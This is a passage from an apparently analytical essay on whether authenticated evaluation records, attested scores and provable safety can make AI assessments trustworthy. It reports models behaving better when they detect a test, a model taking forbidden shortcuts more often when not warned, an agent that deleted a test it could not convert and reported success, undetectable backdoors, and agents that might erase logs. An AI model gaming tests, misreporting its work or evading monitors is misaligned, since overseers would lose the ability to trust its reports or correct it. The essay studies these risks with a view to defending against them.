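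The method works because addition has a known structure that lets the defender replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results, which they call preliminary, for questions whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. They assume nothing about the model, which may have been trained maliciously, but they do need to know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. No one has described a comparable structure for the correct answers to most questions people ask a language model.

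Adding random noise to the input is a simpler defence, but it fails if the trainer knows how much noise to expect and builds a backdoor that survives it.

### Models that recognise a test

Even without a backdoor, a model may make an evaluation misleading by behaving better when it detects that it is being tested. An enclave can keep the test questions secret and attest that the approved program computed the score, but the model still has to read the questions, and they may reveal that it is being tested.

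Models were already good at recognising tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test material and records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, compared with 0.92 for people.

Recognising a test does harm only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs of one task, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

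An attested audit that used the second prompt would have produced a valid certificate for the 7 percent figure. The result is a reason for some caution about Gray Swan's 4.1 percent for the same model, which may have recognised those tests too. But peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative. It compares two prompts on a single artificial task, and a sentence about testing could affect a model in other ways, such as by making it read the rules more carefully.

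### What authentic records are still good for

Supporters of authentication can accept all of this and reply that it removes one class of failure and makes the others easier to study. A developer who knows that nobody altered the scores can conclude that a high score for bad work came from the grader or the task. Kouremetis could separate honest passes from cheated ones only because the records showed what the models had done. AISI's monitor also reads full records of a model's reasoning and actions.

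Records of real use can partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found serious misreporting of success in about 2 percent. In one session, an agent assigned to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it couldn't convert and reported that the conversion was complete, although it had mentioned the deletion in its recorded reasoning. If sealed logs and proofs tied such sessions to the model that an auditor had tested, the auditor could compare the model's behaviour in tests and in real use.

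*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives this reply some support. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled its monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident. However, a list of known incidents will tend to miss any in which the agent did erase the evidence. Future agents may also be better at erasing it, which is an argument for protecting the logs now.

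### When the goal is a formula

Authentic rewards come closest to being correct in computer-checked mathematics. If the checking program accepts a model's proof, the theorem is true, so a signed reward for that result closely matches what the designers wanted to reward.

The remaining risk is that somebody wrote down the wrong theorem. In the proof checker Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. This makes the familiar rule (a − b) + b = a false when a = 2 and b = 3, since the left side equals 3. A person who forgets this may ask for a proof of something other than what they meant. A model can also earn a genuine reward for proving a theorem with impossible conditions, such as a claim about every even prime greater than 2, which is true only because there are no such numbers.

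Mathematicians can usually catch these mistakes by reading the statement, which is often much shorter than its proof. Most other goals are harder to write down. A software test can check that a program sorts a list correctly, but whether an agent has followed the instruction "leave the other teams' files alone unless they no longer need them" depends on facts about people that the grader's formulas don't include.

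### Systems that carry proofs of their own safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people should extend this kind of certainty to AI itself. People would write down requirements, and each system would come with a mathematical proof that it meets them. Special hardware would run only programs that have a valid proof. People could then leave the hard work of writing both the program and the proof to a powerful, untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people.

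Their argument is strong against the problems above. A test only samples a model's behaviour, and the model may detect the test, whereas a proof covers every permitted input, whether or not the model is being monitored. For example, a proof that a loan program's decisions never depend on the last digits of an amount would rule out any backdoor that uses those digits.

Proving such things about a finished neural network is much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues explained in 2022 why undetectable backdoors are an obstacle. If an efficient program could certify from an honest network's weights that small changes to an input never reverse its answer, it would have to reject the backdoored version, and that would make the backdoor detectable. Instead of certifying the network itself, Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier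 to reason about. Whether anyone can do this for the broad abilities of a large language model is an open question.

Critics usually object that the requirements may not capture what people want, and this seems the stronger objection. For example, the designers of a machine that makes DNA to order could prove that it never produces any sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. But people want it never to help anyone make a dangerous organism, and whether a new sequence is dangerous depends on biology. Proving that would require a formal model of cells, bodies and perhaps epidemics, and the proof would be only as good as the model. For an AI system that advises governments or writes software for millions of users, someone would have to define harm for a much larger part of the world.

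Narrower requirements are more realistic. Engineers can precisely specify that a program must never send data to an unapproved address or must never read a signing key. Proving that a program meets such requirements would help protect the records and the reward channel, but people would still have to judge whether the model's work was good.

### What could change each side's mind

A controlled trial could test the claim that authentic records make other failures easier to find. A developer could plant flaws in a set of graders, train models with them, and give one group of auditors authenticated records and another group records that an adversary could edit. If the first group found many more of the flaws, that would be good evidence that authentication also helps with the measurement problem. If both groups missed most of them, there would be little reason to present authentication as a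 step towards correct rewards.

The most useful figure for evaluations would be the difference between a model's cheating rate in attested tests and its rate in authenticated records of ordinary use. A small difference across several developers' models would make certified scores much more informative. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated several times as often without the warning as with it. If models regularly showed a similar gap between ordinary use and attested tests, buyers and regulators would have good reason to give certified scores little weight.

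Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro would have to reconsider if a broadly useful AI system were proved to meet a written safety requirement, and independent experts then failed over a long period to make it cause serious harm without violating that requirement. Supporters should lose confidence if experts keep finding harmful behaviour that the written requirements allow, because better proofs wouldn't fix the requirements.
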